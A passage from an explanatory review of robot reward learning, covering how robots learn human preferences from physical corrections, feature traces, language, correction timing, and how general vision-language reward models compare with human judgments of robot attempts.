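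Participants used significantly less force with the learning robot and spent less time touching it, and its paths came closer to the desired ones. They also rated both robots on 7-point scales, where higher is better:

| | Learning robot | Impedance control |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 5.10 | 1.70 |
| Took little effort to correct | 5.10 | 1.25 |
| Worked with me | 4.80 | 1.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.70 | 4.90 |

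The gap in understanding is large partly because the impedance-controlled robot could not learn anything, and one survey item asked whether the robot had learned from corrections. The reductions in force and time are more informative because they show that the updates were good enough to save people effort on a real arm.

Bajcsy and colleagues had no way to measure what each participant privately wanted, so they chose the goal themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The study therefore tests whether people can convey a known preference by pushing, but not whether the robot can discover an unknown one.

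The learning robot was no more predictable than the standard one. One participant reported that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". Such a sudden change may be welcome when the robot is carrying a cup, but a person standing beside a heavier arm would want to know where it will go next. It helps a little that the robot always replans from the start of the task rather than from wherever the person has just pushed the arm. If it planned from the arm's current position, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel which path it had planned.

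### Unintended learning

In the worked example, an accidental tilt reduced the weight on keeping the cup upright from 0.5 to 0.45. Ten such updates would reduce it to zero. People make these mistakes easily because it is hard to move one part of an arm without disturbing the rest. They then have to push again to undo what the robot wrongly learned.

The same group proposed a simple remedy in 2018, which is to assume that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most, updates its weight, and leaves the others alone. In the example, closeness changed by 0.4 and uprightness by only 0.1, so the weights become 0.2 and 0.5, and the accidental tilt has no effect. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later. (The robot has to scale the features so that changes in height and angle are comparable.)

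The remedy worked well in simulation. Losey and colleagues modelled a clumsy person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The two methods performed identically when the simulated person made no mistakes.

The second user study tested both methods with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had two things to correct. Every participant tried both methods on both tasks, and the researchers told them which method the robot was using. The table compares updating one weight at a time with updating all of them.

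| | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Surprisingly, the method designed to isolate the intended correction did worse on height in the simpler task, where height was the only thing participants needed to fix. Losey and colleagues don't offer a specific explanation, but the rule has an obvious weakness. If someone presses the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup by more than they lower it, the rule updates only the tilt. Suppose the push in the example had raised closeness by 0.4 and lowered uprightness by 0.5. The new weights would be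 0 for closeness and 0.25 for uprightness, so the robot would have learned from the accidental tilt and not from the intended lowering. Updating both weights would at least have raised the weight on closeness to 0.2.

Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot updated more accurately and needed less undoing, but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it. They knew which method the robot was using, so they may also have adapted their pushes to it, which an untrained user would not do. Losey and colleagues suggest that the method is most useful when several features need correcting. The results fit that suggestion, but two tasks are weak evidence for a trend, and the robot had only three features, all easy for people to understand.

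### Explaining a push with words or objects

The robot could let the person say which feature they meant to change, instead of guessing. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken comment such as "stay away from the cones". One call to a language model identifies the features the comment refers to. A second call estimates how much each feature's weight should change and assigns a confidence to that estimate. A specific comment largely determines the new weights, but when the comment is vague, the update relies more on the physical correction and follows nearly the same rule as before.

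On a simulated arm that had to avoid an obstacle, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with physical corrections alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. Using the words only to choose which weights to update reduced the error to just 0.100. This suggests that knowing which feature matters isn't always enough, because the push can still give a poor idea of how much the weight should change. The one-at-a-time method may have the same problem.

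Fifteen non-expert users then tried the method in a driving simulator. It learned their target behaviour more accurately than corrections alone or a version that updated the weights from language alone, and they preferred it to both. However, they did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable than corrections alone. They made physical corrections with a steering wheel, and 12 expert users in a pilot study with a real robot arm used a hand controller, so the results may not transfer fully to pushes on the arm itself. Recording, transcribing and interpreting a comment also took roughly three to six seconds, and an arm could finish passing over the laptop in that time. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to cut this to less than a second.

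A person can also correct a robot by moving the objects around it instead of its arm. When someone drags an arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, changes posture and takes a longer route, and the person may have wanted any of these changes. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot motion while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the edit.

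The researchers tested this with a cup next to the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of their four models could tell from corrections to the arm which object mattered, but one learned a reward close to the true one from edits to the scene. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop, or would make clean edits if they did. The method also suits virtual scenes better than a real kitchen where the robot is already holding hot coffee.

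### When one push only makes sense with the next

The update rule adds up the effects of successive pushes as if they were independent evidence, an assumption that fails when a person can't fix everything at once.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that considers the first push by itself will conclude that the person doesn't mind the bag being squeezed or stretched.

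A robot that waits until the end and learns only from the final path can't improve during the task, and that path may still contain stretches where the bag was squeezed. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate reward. They add up the rewards of the paths that follow each push, giving earlier pushes less weight, and subtract a penalty for the person's total effort. They then compare this score with the best possible score for the same number of pushes under that reward.

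This last comparison solves the grocery problem. If every possible sequence squeezes the bag a little, then a little squeezing isn't evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the computer does it in advance for a list of candidate rewards, and the robot looks up the results while the person is pushing.

Nine people tested the method on two real arms, with five attempts each. The robot had to identify the correct reward from three candidates:

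| What the robot considered | Correct reward identified |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Treating each push separately was no better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. This is a serious problem for the basic update rule, although the task was designed to make individual pushes misleading. In a simpler online test with 15 people and a single simulated robot, the final path alone worked about as well as the full sequence. The method also depends on having the right reward on the list. Three candidates are manageable, but a robot with a dozen features would need a much longer list.

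### What the timing of a correction adds

The methods so far use the force of a push but not the moment when the person decided to step in. That moment could be informative, because someone who lets the arm move for eight seconds before grabbing it was presumably content with most of that movement.

Two Yale studies examined this using the same data. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes how 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it made 64 attempts to put shaped blocks into matching holes. They could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for its successes. In fact, the robot followed paths planned in advance, some of which led to the wrong place, and everyone received the full bonus.

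Wang and colleagues first tried to predict when people would intervene. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, made better predictions than one that used only the efficiency of the path. The efficiency-only model represents the usual noisily rational account, in which people intervene because the path has become too inefficient. This account therefore seems to capture only part of the decision.

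The timing of a correction helped the robot work out where the person wanted the block to go when its only other information was where the person had grabbed the arm and which way they had started to move it. The benefit disappeared when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the path, where the person's hand was usually already close to the goal. Timing also added nothing once the robot had information about where the person let go. It is most useful in the first moments of a correction, when a robot could start to help before the person has finished pushing.

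*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the timing of corrections to learn a score for the robot's behaviour at each moment. It turned each of 876 corrections, all from the first 90% of the planned path, into a set of comparisons like those in RLHF.

Wang and Fitzgerald took some comparisons from after the intervention, matching 30 points along the person's corrected path with 30 along the path the robot would have taken and counting the corrected one as better each time. They took others from before it, assuming that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, so each moment counted as better than the next. They also tried assuming that behaviour improved to a peak and then declined, but this worked less well.

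They tested the learned scores on inferring the correct goal and on forecasting how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. The figures below come from the experiments they used to choose between versions of the model. Lower is better in both columns.

| Source of comparisons | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After the intervention | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
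| Before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |

The path after an intervention is better evidence about where the person wants the robot to go than the path before it, which is better evidence about when they will lose patience. A model that combined the two did well on both tests, though it wasn't significantly better than the best single source on either. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the scores leading up to an intervention, the combined model's forecasts got worse, so it was using the scores' pattern over time as well as their general level. The model also worked about as well on people whose corrections it had never seen.

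These scores came from a neural network. When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced it with a weighted sum of the same features, the error in inferring the goal from the corrected paths rose from 0.07 to 1.57. This suggests that a weighted sum can miss a lot of what people respond to. It doesn't refute the weighted sum that Bajcsy and colleagues used, because Wang and Fitzgerald's features describe the quality of a motion rather than things like cup height.

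The two tests measure what people want only indirectly. Training rewarded the model for identifying the right goal, and the forecasts relied on knowing the true goal, which a robot in a kitchen might not know. Nobody has yet used the learned scores to control a robot and checked whether people correct it less. When people intervene also depends on more than the reward. In earlier work with the same data, members of the Yale group found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent, so a robot that treats every early grab as a sign of bad behaviour would misread some of them.

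## What if the feedback leaves out something the person cares about?

The update rule for pushes can only adjust the weights of features the robot already has. Suppose the coffee arm can measure closeness to the table but not the angle of the cup. Someone sees the cup leaning and twists the gripper upright, which also lowers the arm a little. The robot can measure only that the cup is now closer to the table, so it raises the weight on closeness. Next time it will carry the cup lower, but the cup will still lean.

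A different problem arises when the robot has the right feature but the person didn't attend to it while teaching. Someone who demonstrates the coffee trip five times may concentrate on keeping the cup level and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations could look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares a lot but had too much else to think about.

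### Noticing that no reward fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, addressed the missing feature by changing the role of β, the rationality parameter in the noisily rational model. Instead of using a fixed β, the robot estimates it together with the weights. If some set of weights makes the person's input look like a good choice, β comes out high for those weights. If the input looks like a poor choice under every set of weights, β comes out low for all of them, which suggests that the person cares about something the robot can't represent. (The weights need a fixed overall size for this to work, because doubling every weight and halving β gives exactly the same predictions.)

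The researchers tested this on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a seven-joint arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was correctly low for every set of weights.

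From a new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also kept clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The method can also leave the robot unsure when it has the right feature. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the best path according to the robot's feature drops immediately. A single natural demonstration therefore looked noisy, and it took all 12 together to identify the goal clearly.

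Pushes need a faster calculation. The robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest sufficient push‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on the person's effort. Suppose only downward force brings the cup closer to the table. If someone pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the squared size of the push is 10. The smallest push that lowers the cup equally is 3 units straight down, which has a squared size of 9, so the difference is 1. If the person instead pushes 3 down and 4 sideways, the squared size is 25 and the difference is 16, so the estimate of β is one sixteenth as large. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would be unlikely to push that far sideways.

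The robot converts this estimate into a probability p that the push was about a feature it knows. Bobu and colleagues calibrated the conversion on pushes from another 12 people, whose intentions they knew because they had assigned them. The update rule then becomes roughly:

new weights = old weights + a × p × (F(intended) − F(planned))

In the previous section's example, a push raised the weight on closeness by 0.2. If p is only 0.1, the same push raises it by 0.02.

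In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. For each mistake, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's final path significantly closer to the desired one on the measured features, and its weights shifted less during learning. When the feature was included, Bobu and colleagues found no significant difference from the ordinary update.

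Participants, who didn't know how the two methods worked, noticed less unintended learning with the new one. They didn't think the robot understood them better, which makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push about the cup's angle still leaves the cup leaning. To correct the angle, the robot needs a new feature that represents it.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when the robot's confidence, β, falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it the missing feature with feature traces. A feature trace is a movement from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person holds the gripper over the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

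The feature should fall steadily along each trace, so every earlier state should score higher than every later one. A trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, therefore supplies 741 comparisons. The robot fits a small neural network to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF also uses, but here the network outputs a single feature rather than the whole reward. Extra pairs train the network to give similar values to the starting points of all traces, and likewise to their end points.

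The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and applies the usual update. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) later extended the method to cases where people teach each feature in advance and then demonstrate how to combine them.

Another option is to collect full demonstrations and train a neural network to learn the entire reward from them. Bobu and colleagues compared this with feature traces on a real arm, using an expert teacher and three tasks that each had one missing feature. Feature traces produced a more accurate reward at every amount of data, up to 10 traces or 10 demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more states. One likely reason is that a demonstration shows only good behaviour and mixes several features together, while in a trace the teacher deliberately includes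 a bad position, such as just above the laptop.

Twelve other people taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, since the study took place during the pandemic. Each gave 10 traces for each of three features. The resulting features were far better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than the expert's, although 12 people may be too few to detect a moderate gap. Rewards built on these features also beat the demonstration method, even though that method had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the real arm.

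The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. But someone who pushes a robot away because it makes them uneasy may not know which feature the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. It's hard to say where a trace for comfort should begin.

### Moving the objects instead

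Feature traces involve deliberately putting the robot in bad positions, which is a good reason to teach them in a virtual scene, as Ngui and colleagues do. The environment edits described in the previous section are a variant of the same idea. The person moves an object instead of the arm, and the robot learns a feature whose value falls as the object moves away.

Their most consistent model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving the laptop 20 cm to the left is equivalent to moving the gripper 20 cm to the right. The model can therefore learn the same kind of feature from both traces and edits.

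Edits worked better than moving the arm in the previous section's test with a cup beside the laptop, but they don't always. When a laptop was the only object to avoid and nothing stood beside it, all four models learned the feature from ordinary traces, but only the relational model learned it well from edits. The original network from feature expansive reward learning had too little information about the scene. Two graph networks, which represent objects and the links between them, treated too large an area around the laptop as bad.

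The two kinds of feedback also cover different preferences. People can't use an edit to show that the robot should move more slowly or hold its elbow lower, because an edit doesn't change the motion. Nor can they use a push to show that a cup standing on the table should be further from the laptop, because the robot isn't touching either.

Some preferences also depend on the state of an object. For example, a person may want the robot to avoid the laptop only when it carries an open cup. Ngui and colleagues taught this with traces for the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces for a closed one. The graph networks came close to zero error for the closed cup. The original network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both.

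An edit shows which object matters but not how much. Ngui and colleagues suggest that a person could move an object just far enough to make the scene acceptable, which would show how the person weighs that preference against other considerations. They have not yet tested this.

### Indifference or oversight?

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied the case where the robot has the right features but the demonstrations neglect one of them. Their model replaces the single β with a separate attention parameter for each feature:

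P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁F₁ + β₂w₂F₂ + …)

The weight w₁ is how much the first feature matters to the person, and β₁ is how reliably they act on it while demonstrating. Only their product affects the prediction. If β₁ is zero, the product is zero whatever w₁ is, so every value of w₁ makes the demonstrations equally likely. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and more demonstrations of the same kind can't solve it.

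Suppose two coffee trips keep the cup equally level, but one passes further from the laptop, by 2 units of the distance feature. The model gives these probabilities that the person demonstrates the more distant trip:

| Weight on laptop distance | Attention to it | Probability of the more distant trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |

The second person doesn't care about the laptop. The last person cares a great deal but never thought about it while moving the arm, so their demonstrations are just as random with respect to the laptop.

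The method, called ambiguity-sensitive querying, starts by looking for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. Here are five invented demonstrations:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt (degrees) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Distance to laptop (cm) | 10 | 45 | 22 | 60 | 33 | 380 |

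The two variances, 2.5 and 380, have different units, so they can't be compared directly. The robot needs a baseline for each feature, which it gets from simulated demonstrators. Some optimise the feature and others ignore it, and the variances of these two groups form two reference distributions.

Suppose a laptop variance of 380 is eight times as likely from demonstrators who ignored the laptop as from those who attended to it, and a tilt variance of 2.5 is ten times as likely from demonstrators who attended to tilt as from those who ignored it. The robot scores each set of neglected features by multiplying these ratios. The scores are 80 for the laptop alone, 10 for neither feature, 8 for both and 1 for tilt alone. If all four sets were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 80/99, or 81%.

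The robot then asks about it in words, using a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations that take that distance into account. If the person keeps the cup about 40 cm from the laptop every time, the robot has evidence that distance matters.

The robot fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations but assigns them different attention parameters. In the example, the first five demonstrations count mainly as evidence about tilt, and the new ones mainly as evidence about the laptop. Otherwise, the careless early demonstrations would weaken the evidence from the new ones.

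Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with four features: the cup's angle and its distances from the table, a laptop and a person. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more on the features the robot asked about. When one feature was missing, the method recovered the reward better than random questions did in all four cases. When two were missing, it kept an advantage of varying size across the six possible pairs. Neglecting distance from the table did little harm, because demonstrators who attended to the other three features often kept the cup low anyway.

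In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm with a mug. They gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under each type of request, and the researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations that neglected one feature. The reward scale runs from 0 to 1:

| Request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot first performs the motion it has learned | −0.016 |
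| The robot names the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| The robot names the feature, but the fit treats all demonstrations alike | −0.017 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than the other two requests, but the last row shows that the gain appeared only when the fitting procedure was given information about which feature the new demonstrations addressed. When Merker and colleagues supplied that information for all three types of request, the remaining differences were not significant. In practice, though, a robot would have that information only if it had named the feature. People who watched the robot's motion often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

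A gain of 0.021 is small, and the wording may have limited it. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. As a result, average distances from the laptop varied more when the robot named the feature than with either of the other requests. Participants didn't find this type of request significantly less demanding. Only five of the 12 preferred it, and another five preferred watching the robot first.

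The largest gap in the evidence is that neither experiment tested whether the method can recognise someone who doesn't care about the laptop. The researchers told participants that all four features mattered and always named the one that was really missing, and the simulated demonstrators also cared about all four. Someone indifferent to the laptop, if asked to demonstrate while "focusing on" it, might well keep away from it just to be helpful, and the robot would learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest asking first whether the feature matters at all, which seems necessary.

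### Can a neural network or a language model supply what is missing?

A neural network that learns a reward directly from raw positions has no fixed list of features, so it can in principle represent preferences its designers never thought of. But this flexibility makes a wrong explanation harder to notice. A large enough set of rewards will nearly always contain one that fits a single push or demonstration, so the robot's confidence stays high even if that reward is wrong. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem for their test, and the only remedy they offer is more data from more varied situations.

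Learning one feature at a time reduces the problem without removing it. The networks in feature expansive reward learning picked up accidental correlations when their input included both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave them only the kind of input relevant to each feature. An automatic way of choosing between the two was right about 85% of the time. (A later section covers what happens when such correlations break in a new setting.)

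Language models can help in a different way, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a language model to propose missing features, then checks whether a reward built on the larger set explains the person's demonstrations. Because that method only adds features, the list can grow long and too specific. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can also broaden and remove features. After the instruction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the laptop, broadens it to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant bowl.

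On a simple navigation task that required all three kinds of edit, FLEX reached 0.99 of the best possible reward, while the add-only method reached 0.69. A method that requested a complete new list in one step reached 0.78. Over five successive corrections to a simulated arm, the other methods got worse as spurious features accumulated. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated FLEX better than the add-only method at understanding their intent.

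Removing features is risky because the language model may remove one the person cares about. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Their language model read an instruction and marked which parts of the robot's state were relevant to it. With clear instructions, it kept everything relevant, along with some irrelevant parts. With ambiguous ones, such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant parts. A second step, which used a demonstration to clarify the instruction, removed more of the irrelevant parts but missed 12% of the relevant ones. That difference could be chance, but the second step didn't stop the model from missing relevant parts.

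Deleting everything the language model marked as irrelevant led to poor rewards. Hwang and colleagues got better results by penalising the reward model when its output depended on those parts, which still allows it to use them if the demonstrations support this strongly enough. Other systems could do the same, because evidence from the person's behaviour can then sometimes override the language model's judgement.

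Better language models should make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4o, the now-old model used in FLEX's experiments. But a model can't tell from general knowledge that the wooden bowl on the table belonged to someone's grandmother. The FLEX paper acknowledges that its approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

Ambiguity-sensitive querying has the same weakness. In a version with eight features, Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 remove those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, and instructed it to remove doubtful ones too. This avoids pointless questions about forks and apples, but it also means the robot would never ask about the bowl, however much the distance to the bowl varied between demonstrations. A safer design would let the user see and edit the list of removed features, and would keep checking whether the remaining ones explain the user's corrections.

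## How well do general robot reward models agree with people?

The methods described so far learn one person's reward for one kind of task, such as carrying a cup. Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands and can attempt a wide range of tasks. Each task needs a way to score attempts. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) says that usually either people label attempts by hand or engineers write a reward and tune it by trial and error. To train a robot to put a bowl on a plate, an engineer could reward it for moving the bowl closer to the plate and add a bonus once the gripper lets go. That reward can't score towel folding, so the work grows with each new task.

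A general reward model takes an instruction and a video of any attempt to follow it, and returns a score. Most start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods of this kind in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. Some early ones used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, and treated the match between the camera image and the instruction as the reward. More recent ones learn from large collections of robot videos.

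### What the models predict

These models don't all predict the same thing, though most papers call the output a reward. The main kinds are below, each with what a good model might output when the coffee is halfway to the table.

| Output | Question | Answer for the coffee trip |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Is the task done? | No |
| Progress | How much of the task is done? | 50% |
| Comparison | Which of two moments or attempts is better? | This moment is better than the one five seconds ago |
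| Expected return | How well will this go if the current policy continues? | Very well, because this policy rarely spills |

Some models give several of these outputs at once. The differences between the outputs matter most when something goes wrong. When a robot arm drops a sugar cube on the way to the cup, a progress score should fall, but the expected return can stay high if the policy usually picks the cube up again.

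Progress is harder to judge than success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same image can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the task and on what happened earlier. For example, a cup in mid-air may be on its way to the table or back from it.

Training labels for progress are also rough. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate models from the same VLM, for comparison, progress and completion. They took the labels from the order of frames in videos, without human annotation, so a frame 40% of the way through a video got a progress label of 0.4. On new videos, the trained progress model came within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the original VLM. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the labels. If an arm spends half the video lining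 up its grasp, the frame where it closes its gripper is labeled 0.5, even though the task isn't half done.

### How researchers train them

The simplest approach needs no robot training at all. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which asks an ordinary VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each frame of a video. When they showed the frames in order, the VLM tended to give steadily rising numbers, whatever the robot did. So they shuffled the frames, which forced the VLM to look at what each one contained. They still told it which frame came first, because many videos make equal sense backwards. (Opening a drawer looks like closing it in reverse.)

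Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a small network on successful demonstrations. The target for each frame is its position in the video divided by the video's length, so frame 6 of 10 gets 0.6. A network trained only on successes may also score failures highly, so they made artificial failures. They paired videos with the wrong instructions and set the target to zero. They also played some videos forward to a random frame and then backward. If a ten-frame video of a robot lifting a cup reverses after frame 6, the next three targets are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the clip looks roughly like a robot losing its grip.

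Liang, Lin and colleagues note that a real drop looks different from a rewound video because it unfolds forward in time. In the rewound video, the cup moves gently back down to the counter, while a dropped cup falls and may break.

RoboReward, the model from Lee and colleagues, gives a single grade from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. A 1 means no relevant change, a 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and a 5 means it met them all. Most of the training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, nearly all successful. To get failures, the researchers cut successful videos short or kept a video and changed its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot.

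The larger version of RoboReward had an average error of 0.67 grades on 2,831 test examples whose grades people had checked, slightly better than the best general-purpose VLM in the comparison, GPT-5 mini, at 0.69. A further experiment on the smaller version shows how much the artificial failures contributed:

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena attempts |
|---|---|---|
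| With artificial failures | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without them | 1.45 | 0.80 |

Artificial failures helped a great deal on the whole test, but most of that test also used artificial failures made the same way. On the attempts from RoboArena, a network of human evaluators set up by Atreya and colleagues, the failures were real, and the artificial ones made no difference.

RoboReward can still miss plain mistakes. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that had to put an onion in a pot, but put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot does the requested action to a different object. The attempt deserved a 1, but the two versions of RoboReward gave it a 4 and a 5. The researchers picked this one example to show off a competing model, so it doesn't tell us how often such mistakes happen.

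*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of labeling failed attempts. If a robot picks up a cup, drops it, picks it up again and then stops, it isn't clear how much progress to assign each frame, but the attempt is clearly worse than a successful demonstration. The paper's model, Robometer, therefore learns from comparisons between whole attempts as well as from t/T targets on demonstrations, and it also learns to predict success.

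The training set holds over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, plus videos of people, and deliberately includes failed attempts. Software builds the comparisons by ranking a demonstration above a failed attempt, a video of the right task above a video of the wrong one, and a forward video above a rewound one. The model receives eight frames from each video in a pair, so it can't use length as a clue.

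The researchers then tested whether the final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order, using videos they collected at three institutions. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The better version of RoboReward reached 0.50.

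This is good evidence that comparisons and real failures help. However, Robometer's comparisons differ from the human preferences used in RLHF. "Better" mostly means closer to finishing the right task, because nobody watched two successful attempts and chose the one they liked.

### Do their rankings match human rankings?

Tian and colleagues tested three reward models against the judgments of RoboArena's evaluators. They retrained ReWiND on Open X-Embodiment and used GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM. The third model, Robo-Dopamine, is a VLM that its developers trained further to predict progress. It also needs an image of the finished task.

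The study used 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts. Whenever the human evaluator had scored two attempts at the same task differently, the researchers checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the evaluator did. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Kind of task | Agreement with the human order |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to middle 0.6 range |
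| Using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard | 0.52–0.62 |

Each range covers all three models, so the worst model was barely better than chance at judging tool use. The figures for harder tasks are less certain, because the study had only 47 tasks with tools and 30 with pouring, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks. Human evaluators would also disagree with each other on close calls, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target.

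The models can fail to penalize mistakes. Tian and colleagues recorded their own robot trying to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another video, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. In both cases, the models seem to have rewarded the robot for moving through the usual stages of the task.

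The scoring method may account for some of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by adding up each model's rewards over all the steps. If a model predicts progress, this favours attempts that get most of the way quickly. Suppose one attempt's score rises steadily from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten frames, for a total of 5.5. Another attempt scores 0.3, then 0.6, then stays at 0.8 for the remaining eight frames. Its total is 7.3, although it never finishes. The totals could therefore rank the two attempts in the wrong order even if the model scored every frame correctly.

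### Would more examples of failure help?

Tian and colleagues blame the errors mainly on a shortage of "bad" data. Robot attempts are expensive to produce, and few failures are made public. Researchers filter failures out of datasets because most robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and companies tend to keep their failure records private.

The researchers tested whether examples of failures help by adding them to GVL's prompt in three stages. They began with written descriptions of common failures at each task, which a language model had condensed from the evaluators' comments. These made little difference. A VLM given the description "the robot grasps the object but fails to release it" can still miss that failure in a video.

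Adding videos of the failures improved agreement by about 8 points on simple tasks, where the mistakes tend to be obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. It did not help with tool use. Adding a reward for each step of the failed attempt, to show GVL where the score should drop, raised agreement on tool use and pouring by about 10 points.

RoboArena has only one score per attempt, so the researchers had to produce the step-by-step rewards themselves. They ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of rewards that ranked the pair as the human had. They then used the rewards for the worse attempt as the example. This turns one human judgment into many labels, but the examples came from the same tasks that GVL then judged. The result shows that a model can use failures at a task to judge other attempts at it, but it is weaker evidence that failures at one task help with another,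 which is what a general reward model needs.

Tian and colleagues also respond to four objections.

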